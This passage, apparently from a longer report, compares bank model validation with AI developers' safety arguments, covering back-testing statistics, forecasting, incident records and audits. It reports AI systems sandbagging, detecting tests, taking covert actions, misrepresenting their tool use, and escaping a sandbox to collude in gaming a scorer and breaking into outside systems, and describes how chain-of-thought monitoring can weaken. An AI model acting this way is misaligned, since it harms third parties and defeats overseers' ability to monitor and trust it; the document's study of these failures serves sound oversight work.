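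Suppose a developer did so and claimed that its AI models had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any one year. The natural unit for testing this claim is a company-year, which is one developer operating for one year. If the yearly probability is *p* and the company-years are independent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, since a higher *p* would make an event-free record implausible. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

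Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe. Five developers would need 600 years to accumulate them, and the twelve whose safety policies METR counted would need 250. Five developers operating for five years without a catastrophe provide 25 company-years, for which the exact bound is 11.3%, so their record would not rule out a yearly risk of one in nine per developer.

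By the same arithmetic, 25 company-years would pass without a catastrophe 78% of the time if the true yearly risk were 1%, ten times the claimed ceiling, and 98% of the time if it were exactly 1 in 1,000. A clean record would therefore give a reviewer who suspected that the developer was wrong hardly any more reason to believe the developer. In the Basel test, by contrast, a model with three times the proper rate of exceedances gets into the green zone only about 13% of the time.

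Even these figures are too generous, because company-years are not independent. Developers use similar training methods and safeguards, so a hidden weakness in one company's models may well be present in another's. In the extreme case, where each year either all five developers suffer a catastrophe or none does, the 25 company-years amount to only five trials, and the upper bound is 45%.

The company-years also differ from one another. Developers replace their leading AI models within months and change the safeguards around them, sometimes while a model is in use. An event-free year with a weak model is little evidence about a stronger one, which may be able to do things the earlier model could not. OpenAI's earlier years without a catastrophe are poor evidence about the model it judged Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, because in its own judgement none of the models it used in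 those years had reached that level. The Basel Committee declined to compare estimates with results over ten days because the portfolio changes too much in that time, and over a year an AI developer changes the models and safeguards that its safety claims cover.

A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than its absence. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 25 company-years would be only about 2.5%, so a single event would cast serious doubt on the claim. But a bank can correct its model after an exceedance and carry on trading the next day, whereas an AI developer would be correcting its safety argument after the catastrophe that argument was supposed to prevent.

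Lesser failures are far more common than catastrophes, and developers can learn from them. Incident records and scored forecasts might supply part of the missing evidence, but neither directly tests the claim about catastrophe.

### Why pre-release test results are not outcomes

Developers have many results from tests run before release, but these are not a substitute for a track record. In banking, the equivalent is good performance on data held back during development, which the 2011 guidance does not count as a back-test. A test before release shows what an AI model did under the test's conditions, while the safety argument is about what the model will do when millions of people use it, some of them hostile, with tools and instructions the testers may not have thought of.

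A test can show that an AI model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one. If the model designs a working attack in a test, the developer knows it can do so. If the model fails, a more skilful user might still succeed by giving it better instructions or training it further. Collman and colleagues therefore argue that a test establishes a lower bound on what a model can do, and that several developers' frameworks treat measured capability as actual capability. They also expect highly capable models to be able to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Tests would then be least reliable after a large jump in ability, when the developer most needs them.

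Tests of behaviour, as opposed to capability, have a related weakness called evaluation awareness. An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave AI models transcripts from both tests and real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

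*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that models behave differently when they can tell a test from real use. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding information from a user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they recognised a test and more if they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, so a developer that reported only the two percentages could overstate what the training had achieved.

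By early 2026 the problem was affecting outside evaluations. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined early versions of the model. Apollo found nothing highly egregious, but the model often remarked that it was in a test. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether its aims match its developer's intentions) without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

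Banks face a mild form of this problem. A loan applicant who knows what a credit model rewards can tailor an application to it. But the bank later sees whether the applicant repays, and if enough applicants have gamed the model, the bank will see it in the default rate. An AI developer can make its tests more realistic and watch for misbehaviour after release, but it has no comparable later record for checking whether a reassuring test result about catastrophe was right.

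Tests are still useful to a safety reviewer. In bank terms, they are part of the evidence on conceptual soundness, along with sensitivity analysis and stress tests. A bad result alone can defeat a safety argument, but a good result supports it only as far as the reviewer has reason to think the test resembles real use.

### Bank models that cannot be back-tested either

Banks also depend on models that lack an adequate record for back-testing, such as models of operational risk, of loans that almost never default, and of losses in a severe recession. Supervisors expect effective challenge of those models too, so someone could argue that the bank template can also be used at AI developers.

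Operational risk is the risk of loss from failures of processes, people or systems, or from outside events. It covers rogue trading, fines for misconduct and natural disasters. Under Basel II's Advanced Measurement Approach, supervisors could let a bank use an internal model to set its own capital for this risk. The model had to estimate the annual loss that the bank had a 0.1% chance of exceeding.

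That is a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year, the same as in the imaginary developer's claim. No bank had a record nearly long enough to check it. Loss records typically went back to about 2000 and often lacked the rare disasters that mattered most. Banks filled the gaps with losses at other firms, hypothetical scenarios and assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

In *Op Risk Squared*, a speech to operational-risk specialists, the OCC official Levonian (2012) explained why back-tests gave validators little help in checking how a bank's model combined losses from different business lines. The model did this with a copula, a mathematical function that describes how likely those losses are to be large at the same time. Most common copulas are similar for ordinary losses but differ for extreme ones. A back-test uses mainly ordinary losses, so it can hardly distinguish between them, even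 though the choice of copula may greatly affect the capital figure. Levonian suggested comparing the results of several models instead.

Levonian nonetheless applied the 2011 guidance in full, and the speech contains questions that a validator could ask without waiting for outcomes. How did the bank rescale other firms' losses to fit its own size? Did it study how the threshold for recording a loss would affect the results, or did it choose the threshold for convenience? Has it divided its losses among so many categories that each contains too few to support an estimate? A safety reviewer can ask similar questions about how a developer chose its tests and thresholds.

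The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) later proposed withdrawing these models because they were complex and banks built them in too many different ways. The resulting capital figures were hard to compare, and confidence in them had suffered. The committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) adopted the change and added that the capital had not been enough to cover some banks' losses in the financial crisis, and that losses such as fines for misconduct are hard to predict with internal models.

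The committee did not give the lack of back-tests as its reason, but the two problems are probably related. When there are many outcomes, banks whose models give very different answers can check the models against those outcomes and discard the worst. With few outcomes in the tail, the differences can persist, and a bank has a motive to prefer the model that requires the least capital. Levonian had heard bankers express roughly that preference.

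Under the new approach, a bank's capital depends on a measure of its income and on its own losses over ten years. Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016), in *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, found that this formula did not respond properly when a bank's risks changed, and *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) calls it unstable and insensitive to risk. According to the trade-press article *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks planned to reuse the old models for Pillar 2, the part of the rules under which banks and supervisors assess risks that the standard formulas miss. This suggests that an untested model can be worth keeping as an aid to judgement even when supervisors no longer trust it to set minimum capital.

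### Loans that almost never default

Banks also lend to governments, other banks and large companies that rarely default. With few or no defaults, a bank cannot simply calculate a default rate from its own history, and a back-test reveals little. The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) does not forbid models for such portfolios on that ground alone, and it lists ways to make up for the missing data. Banks can pool their records, merge similar rating grades, or study defaults over several years and convert the result to a yearly rate. They can compare their ratings with agency ratings, bond prices or expert opinion. In some cases, they can count a fall to the lowest non-default rating as a default.

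If the estimate is still too unreliable, a bank can use the estimate's upper bound to calculate capital. Suppose a bank has lent to 200 large companies for five years without a default. The best estimate of the default rate from that record alone is zero, which is implausible. The record covers 1,000 borrower-years (200 × 5), so the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of about 0.3% a year. The bank can hold capital against a 0.3% default rate and keep lending, although it should allow for the chance that many borrowers fail in the same recession.

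A developer that applied the same rule to five event-free years at five companies would have to assume an 11% yearly chance of catastrophe. No developer could sensibly argue that this risk is acceptable. The rule works in a bank because the bank has many borrowers and can still operate using the cautious figure. A developer has neither advantage, so it has to rely on its safety argument to justify a lower estimate.

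Even for loans, supervisors have become less willing to trust models without enough data. The Basel Committee's *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016) proposed barring internal models where banks could not estimate the inputs reliably enough. In 2017, the Committee concluded that some assets, including low-default loans, "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly". It withdrew the most permissive approach for loans to financial institutions and large companies, but let banks continue with a more restricted one. It also set minimum values for estimated default rates and other inputs, and stopped banks from using internal models to reduce their total risk-weighted assets, which determine their minimum capital, below 72.5% of what the standard formulas produce.

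### Losses in a recession that has not happened

A stress-test model estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe but plausible scenario, such as a sharp rise in unemployment combined with a fall in property prices. The exact scenario usually never happens, so validators have no actual losses to compare with the forecast. They can enter the actual unemployment and property prices of a past year and check whether the model reproduces that year's losses. This check is useful for ordinary years and for recessions in the bank's records, but less useful for a recession worse than any of those, when relationships that held in milder times may no longer hold.

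Levonian used operational risk in bank stress tests as an example of how unsettled such models can be. Some operational losses probably rise in a recession, but banks had done little analysis of how much, and some banks might be counting the same losses twice. Reasonable people disagreed even about how operational risk belonged in a stress test, yet banks used the tests to plan their capital.

Stress testing is the bank precedent that looks most like a safety argument. Both deal with conditions that nobody has observed, and a reviewer has to judge whether the scenario is severe enough and whether each step from cause to loss is credible. But a bank modeller can draw on real defaults from past recessions, and the losses in a hypothetical recession would come through the same loans and the same kinds of borrower.

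### What supervisors ask for when data are lacking

The Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance lets a bank use models like these before it has fully validated them, if it reports the gap and applies "other compensating controls". Staff who control model risk may grant temporary exceptions to the usual validation, but these should come with deadlines for completing it and limits on use until then. Management should also consider the gaps across all the bank's models together, since several may share the same untested assumption.

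A bank may hold extra capital against model risk, but the agencies are wary of claims that an estimate is conservative. Taking an extreme point from a distribution does not protect the bank if the distribution is wrong, and an assumption that was conservative at first may not stay so. The agencies want a bank to define and measure how conservative an estimate is, and to explain this to the people who use the model. A safety reviewer could demand the same of a developer that calls its risk estimate conservative.

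A deadline for finishing validation makes sense when results will arrive, but a developer could wait decades and still not have enough results to validate a claim about catastrophe. In their 2026 revision, the Federal Reserve and OCC kept the point that where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, quantitative comparison with outcomes helps to evaluate that judgement. A safety argument also relies heavily on judgement, but has no comparable check on it.

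### How much of the difference is one of degree

Most of the statistical difference between banks and AI developers is one of degree. A bank's 99.9% operational-risk estimate and a developer's claimed catastrophe risk of 1 in 1,000 are about equally far beyond what one institution's record could confirm. Banks come closer to confirming their estimates because they have more related evidence, including smaller losses, other banks' losses, market prices and past recessions. Developers might narrow this gap by collecting more evidence of their own. Developers also replace their models rapidly, but banks' products and markets change too, so this difference is also one of degree, though a large one.

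Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, looks more like a difference in kind. Borrowers do not default less often while a validator examines a loan portfolio. People can deceive a bank, as JPMorgan's traders did when they chose their own valuations, but the market eventually reveals what the positions are worth. If an AI model behaves well only when observed, test results could be most reassuring when the safety argument is false.

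At their worst, the possible harms from frontier AI also differ in kind from a bank's losses. A bank can hold extra capital to allow for uncertainty in its estimates, and if an estimate proves too low, its owners and creditors bear most of the loss, sometimes with public help. Capital cannot compensate people killed in a catastrophe. Collman and colleagues point out that there are limits to how badly most human projects can fail, but there may be none for frontier AI.

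Bank practice therefore shows that effective challenge is possible without back-testing. Validators have challenged operational-risk and stress-test models for years by attacking their assumptions, and safety reviewers can do the same. But this doesn't establish that such challenge is enough to rely on when the stakes are highest. When the Basel Committee lost confidence in banks' least testable models, it could fall back on standard formulas, minimum values and more capital. A developer whose reviewers lose confidence in a safety argument has no standard formula for catastrophic risk, so it has to find better evidence, restrict the AI model or leave it unused.

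## What can stand in for a record of outcomes

For models with long forecast horizons, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve recommended early-warning measures that begin very shortly after a bank introduces the model. For thirty-year mortgages, a validator might count the borrowers who miss a payment in their first six months and compare that count with the number the model implies. Missed payments are a good early warning because nearly every borrower who defaults misses some payments first. If twice as many borrowers as expected fall behind, the default forecast is probably too low, and the bank can tighten its lending before most of the losses arrive.

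An AI developer needs measures of mild failures that are informative about catastrophes. A mild failure is informative if it is a necessary step toward the catastrophe, or if the same safeguard is supposed to prevent both. Otherwise, a developer can count mild failures for years and learn little about the risk of catastrophe. The main candidates are scored forecasts, reviews of past decisions, incidents, and tests in which someone hides a flaw for reviewers to find.

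### Scoring forecasts

Suppose an AI model gives a dangerous answer to a certain kind of request once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who tries 100 such requests has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a million requests from users would produce about 100 dangerous answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such rare failures from small tests. For each request in a small test set, they estimated the probability that the model would misbehave, instead of just recording whether it did so in a single attempt. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the researchers added requests, so they could extend the pattern to larger sets. They tried this on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, and could forecast misbehaviour in sets up to about a thousand times larger than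 those they had tested.

This does test the extrapolation, but the larger sets contained the same sort of requests as the small ones, and actual users make requests that no tester thought of. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) came closer to actual use by building tests from past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. A newer model wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for misbehaviour. The method showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. A developer can treat such a result as a forecast and check it later by counting the same behaviour in real traffic.

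Results from a deliberate search for failures are less suitable as a substitute for a record of outcomes. Anthropic's alignment researchers advise caution about their own frequency estimates because they searched for interesting failures, often with details tailored to the models they were testing. Such a rate shows that a failure is possible but is a poor guide to how often users will see it.

Once people write their forecasts as probabilities, anyone can score them. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a developer and a safety reviewer each make three forecasts about a new model's first month in use:

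| Event | Developer's forecast | Reviewer's forecast | Did it happen? | Developer's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreports its work more often than a stated rate | 10% | 40% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| An outside tester defeats a safeguard | 30% | 60% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The model exceeds a set score on research tasks | 20% | 50% | No | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | | 0.45 | 0.26 |

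The reviewer scored better than the developer but slightly worse than someone answering 50% every time. The developer looks overconfident, while the reviewer may be skilled or just pessimistic. Three forecasts are too few to tell, but a few dozen over several releases would give a manager a better basis than reputation for judging them both.

Developers can also forecast what their next model will be able to do. Anthropic tracks its models on a capability index and compares them with the extrapolated trend. Measuring the forecast error in months makes it easy to compare across releases. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, that its Opus model landed on the trend line and its Mythos model was several months ahead of it.

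An accurate forecast of the index could still have missed a larger jump in the research ability that Anthropic was worried about. Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the index, or about a month's progress by thezvi's estimate. But it diagnosed 62.8% of a set of past research problems from inside the company, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff.

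A forecast also needs a result that everyone will accept. One threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI doing the research. If the effective scale of AI training ordinarily grew 9-fold each year, it would grow 81-fold at double the pace. The company treats this threshold as an early warning. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI assistance had doubled the speed of its research.

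METR examined the same question, with extensive access to non-public data, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If someone had forecast in February that Anthropic would stay below the threshold until July, nobody could now score that forecast with confidence.

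Even a perfect scoring system would provide little evidence about the probability of catastrophe, because years without one barely distinguish a low risk from a higher one. If two people put one company's yearly risk at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a year passes without a catastrophe, their Brier scores are 0.000001 and 0.0001, both nearly perfect. A good record of forecasting everyday misbehaviour doesn't solve this problem, because a forecaster may be well calibrated on common events and badly wrong about rare ones.

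Jones and colleagues' method partly answers this objection because it uses common failures to predict rare ones. It should work when rare failures are the far end of a smooth range, as when an unusual request happens to get past a model's training, but not when a model behaves well until it judges that misbehaviour would succeed. The blogger thezvi expects tipping points of roughly this kind, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and propensities among the limitations of its argument. Scored forecasts are therefore much better evidence about careless failures at large scale than about deliberate sabotage.

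### Looking back at past decisions

Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to review what came before it. The company must explain decisions to use new models internally, and discuss noteworthy cases where its safeguards differed from those it had described and how this affected the level of risk. It must also report changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and any goals it missed. This review took up less than a page of the February 2026 report, which is understandable because the policy was new.

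Anthropic uses automated filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in their coverage that lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. In its August report, the company also reclassified the February risk as low instead of very low.

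A claim that weapons risk is very low depends on the filters running, and Anthropic discovered that they had not been running for one group of users. Correcting the claim didn't require a biological attack, or even an attempted one. A developer can therefore look back and test the premises of a claim about catastrophe even when the catastrophe never happens. The usual objection, that only mild failures leave a record, is weaker here because the missing filter was one of the safeguards against the severe failure.

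Anthropic also raised its current estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". According to thezvi, the company also disclosed several process failures. It had trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, exposed models' written reasoning to graders, and run unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Grading the reasoning is a concern because it may teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, and Anthropic's monitors rely partly on reading that reasoning.

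The ratings themselves are still hard to score because, as thezvi points out, very low, low and medium risk do not seem to have strict definitions. A change from one label to the next might mean that the estimated risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. A bank's validator would ask for the number behind the label, or at least for an advance statement of which discoveries would change it.

The same vagueness affects goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal the company set in February 2026. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method for getting past its chemical and biological filters that was at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays for finding such weaknesses. It had "moderate confidence" of success and judged that it had met the goal on 6 October, after comparing its automated system with bounties it ran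 between April and September.

The forecast's Brier score is 0.16 if "moderate confidence" meant 60%, and 0.01 if it meant 90%. Either way, the forecast was about whether the company could complete a piece of work. Meeting the goal should help the company find holes in its filters, but it does not show how much risk remains.

Decisions about internal use are harder to revisit fairly. Before using Model 2 widely inside the company, Anthropic carried out a review and first deployed the model to a limited extent where controls were better. The review was much shorter than a full assessment and consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Someone who reviews such a decision six months later already knows that no disaster followed, which makes almost any decision seem reasonable. Decision-makers could reduce this bias by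 recording what they expect to happen, how confident they are and what would change their minds. A later reviewer could then compare events with those expectations.

### Incidents as failed predictions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack, most commonly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

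Testing such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, makes sense only if the sandbox will contain them or staff will quickly notice when it doesn't. In the Hugging Face incident, both assumptions proved wrong. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then.

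An incident like this is far more informative than a year without one. Suppose a developer puts the yearly chance of a serious escape at 1 in 1,000 and a reviewer puts it at 1 in 10. A year without an escape favours the developer's estimate by only about 1.1 to 1, while a single escape favours the reviewer's by 100 to 1. OpenAI's break-in should greatly reduce confidence in any safety argument that relied on the same containment, including arguments about models not involved in the attack.

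The extent of the damage depends on the cause, as it does when a bank investigates an exceedance. METR wants AI developers to keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers investigate the causes of the worst ones. The researchers would ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedy would address the cause or only prevent a repeat of the same incident.

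The Hugging Face investigation could answer only some of these questions. Greenblatt writes that its agreed scope covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or planned remedies. The investigation therefore established that containment had failed, but not which safeguards should have prevented it or whether OpenAI had fixed them.

There had been earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. That month, METR published a report on 44 incidents across the industry in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from sandboxes and attempts to hide what they had done. In the bank guidance's terms, these were early-warning measures. A developer that had forecast how many such events to expect, and set a threshold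 for review, might have reconsidered its containment before July.

Anthropic's experience shows how much an incident record depends on someone looking for incidents. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, the company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had built the tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet.

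That search overlooked some transcripts. In August 2026, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Evidence of the incident was already in the company's files when it issued its February report. After finding this case, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

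These figures also show why an incident count needs a sensible denominator. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The first rate is much more useful to a reviewer, because Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet in those 141,000 cases, and the wider search also covered many ordinary tests and training environments. A developer that quoted only the second rate could make its models seem about 2,500 times safer than the first rate would suggest.

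Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In one case, according to the letter from Casar's office, Mythos 5 recognised that its planned action would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. The model caused harm because it wrongly thought it was in a test, whereas developers usually worry that suspecting a test will make a model behave well.

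Incidents are strong evidence when they reveal a broken safeguard. Containment and monitoring are supposed to work whatever a model is trying to do, but they failed against OpenAI's agents, which were trying to cheat on a test and, in the investigators' view, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A model that took more care to avoid detection would presumably have been harder to stop. Critics could reply that none of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, and that a model that intended serious harm might behave very differently. This is a good reason not to calculate the probability of catastrophe from a count of break-ins. A low count is also much weaker evidence of safety, since the most worrying failures may go undetected.

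### Planted flaws

Forecasts and incidents test what a developer believes about its models. A developer can also test its reviewers directly by hiding a defect that only the test's organisers know about and seeing whether the reviewers find it.

Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) did this with an AI model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained the model to do whatever it believed would earn high scores from reward models, the AI systems that rate answers during training, even when users would not want it. They invented 52 quirks for these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and taught the model about them through made-up documents. They also trained it not to reveal its objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes.

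Three teams found the hidden objective. They had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and their methods included searching the data, analysing the model's internal activity and provoking unusual behaviour. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests and read its answers, did not find the objective. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although one failure is weak evidence. All four teams examined the same flawed model, so the experiment could not measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm about a sound model.

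Developers have also begun to test some of their automated checks. The August Risk Report includes evaluations of the monitors that scan Anthropic's internal use of its models. According to thezvi's summary, the first stage mostly did well. A second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases. A METR staff member looked for weaknesses in the monitoring and found several new ones, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic also intends to adversarially test its methods for auditing models, as part of its plans for models that can automate AI research.

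A developer could extend the method to written safety arguments. It would insert flaws into some arguments from past releases, then give them to reviewers who had not worked on those releases. It would also include unaltered arguments so that reviewers could not get full marks by objecting to everything. The developer could base the flaws on real failures. One document might say that filters cover all users when they leave out contractors, and another might assume that a test environment has no internet access without evidence that anyone checked. A third could contain an arithmetic error like the one in JPMorgan's spreadsheet.

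The organisers can also use the results to make a rough estimate of how many genuine flaws remain, a technique that software engineers call error seeding. Suppose they plant 20 flaws and the reviewers find 14 of them (70%), along with 7 previously unknown genuine flaws. If genuine flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 7 are about 70% of all the genuine flaws, so there were probably about 10 and 3 remain. With only 20 planted flaws, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, which puts the total number of genuine flaws between about 8 and 15.

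JPMorgan used a model that its own reviewers had faulted, so the organisers of a rehearsal could also follow each objection to the executives and see whether the executives would have delayed the release. This would measure the reviewers' influence as well as their ability to spot mistakes. The organisers would have to keep the altered documents well away from real decisions.

Tests with planted flaws may overstate how well reviewers catch real ones if the reviewers know they are being tested. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. When half the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Reading a safety argument is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved a long series of sound arguments may similarly become careless. Airports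 deal with this by inserting images of fictional weapons into ordinary baggage scans. A developer could insert an occasional altered section into routine reviews and reveal it before anyone acted on it.

More fundamentally, people can plant only flaws they have thought of, while a catastrophe might come from one nobody has imagined, so a high detection rate offers limited reassurance. A low rate is much more informative, because reviewers who miss a third of the known kinds of mistake are unlikely to do better with unknown kinds. The difficulty of the flaws also matters. Almost anyone can insert an arithmetical error, but planting a mistaken assumption about how a new AI model might evade its monitors requires the organisers to understand the model about as well as the people who built it.

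## Reviewers who need skills at the research frontier

Finding real flaws in a safety argument may take as much understanding of the AI model as planting them does. According to the second premise of the argument from four conditions, few people know enough to find such flaws, and most of them are busy building models. In April 2026, two groups of outside reviewers completed detailed criticisms of safety arguments, one written by Anthropic and the other by Google DeepMind. We can test the premise by asking what a person would have needed to know to spot each flaw the reviewers listed.

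### Competence when the methods are new

The Federal Reserve and OCC's 2011 guidance says validators should have technical skill and knowledge of the business. It also says the developer's judgement should be consistent with "published research" and "sound industry practice", so validators can rely partly on the profession's knowledge when they assess it. A validator reviewing a model of mortgage defaults can look up decades of studies on why borrowers default and find out which variables other lenders use. If the developer has ignored the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, the validator can object without ever having built such a model.

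Safety reviewers can borrow much less from existing research and standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and found no stable scientific consensus, partly because the technology changes so fast. Most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and deal with narrow systems.

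The paper divides the open problems by cause, and the cause determines how much the bank yardstick helps. Where experts disagree about the science, a reviewer has no settled research against which to judge the developer's choices. Where AI developers' habits conflict with established risk management, both sides can be right when the developer says it follows industry practice and the reviewer objects that other industries would not accept it. The yardstick works as intended only where experts agree on what to do and a developer has failed to do it. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area with few listed problems may be one that researchers don't yet understand well enough to identify its problems.

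Published findings about monitoring can go out of date quickly. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that leading models had little control over what this reasoning contained. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning will have trouble hiding a plan from anyone who reads it.

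Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how training affects whether a model's written reasoning can be monitored. Models that are better at predicting text can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it does write. OpenAI's researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. This matters for safety reviewers because OpenAI describes monitorability as "a core pillar" of its safety cases.

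The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reached a similar conclusion from its own tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

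The March finding accurately described the models of the time, and the later work describes where models are heading. A reviewer who compared a safety argument with published research in March could have found it well supported, but by December the same argument would have needed revision. A well-read reviewer had some warning in May, when AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* presented a report, drawing on 25 expert interviews, about how oversight could deteriorate.

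Developers also keep some of the relevant research to themselves. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company removed technical details from the public version about how it filters training data, how it trains its models and how the models differ between generations. METR saw the full text and thought the redactions were reasonable, since the details would plausibly help competitors. A reviewer without that access could not have compared these methods with published research.

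### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report has a section on automated research and development, which covers the danger that an AI model could do research well enough to speed up hazardous technologies. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understands that field best. It concluded that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

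Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work could no longer show what Opus 4.6 was unable to do, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which preceded its review of the August report, examines that survey closely. METR had the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

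The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, each would have chosen that answer and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous no, even though 40% is far from a very low chance. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

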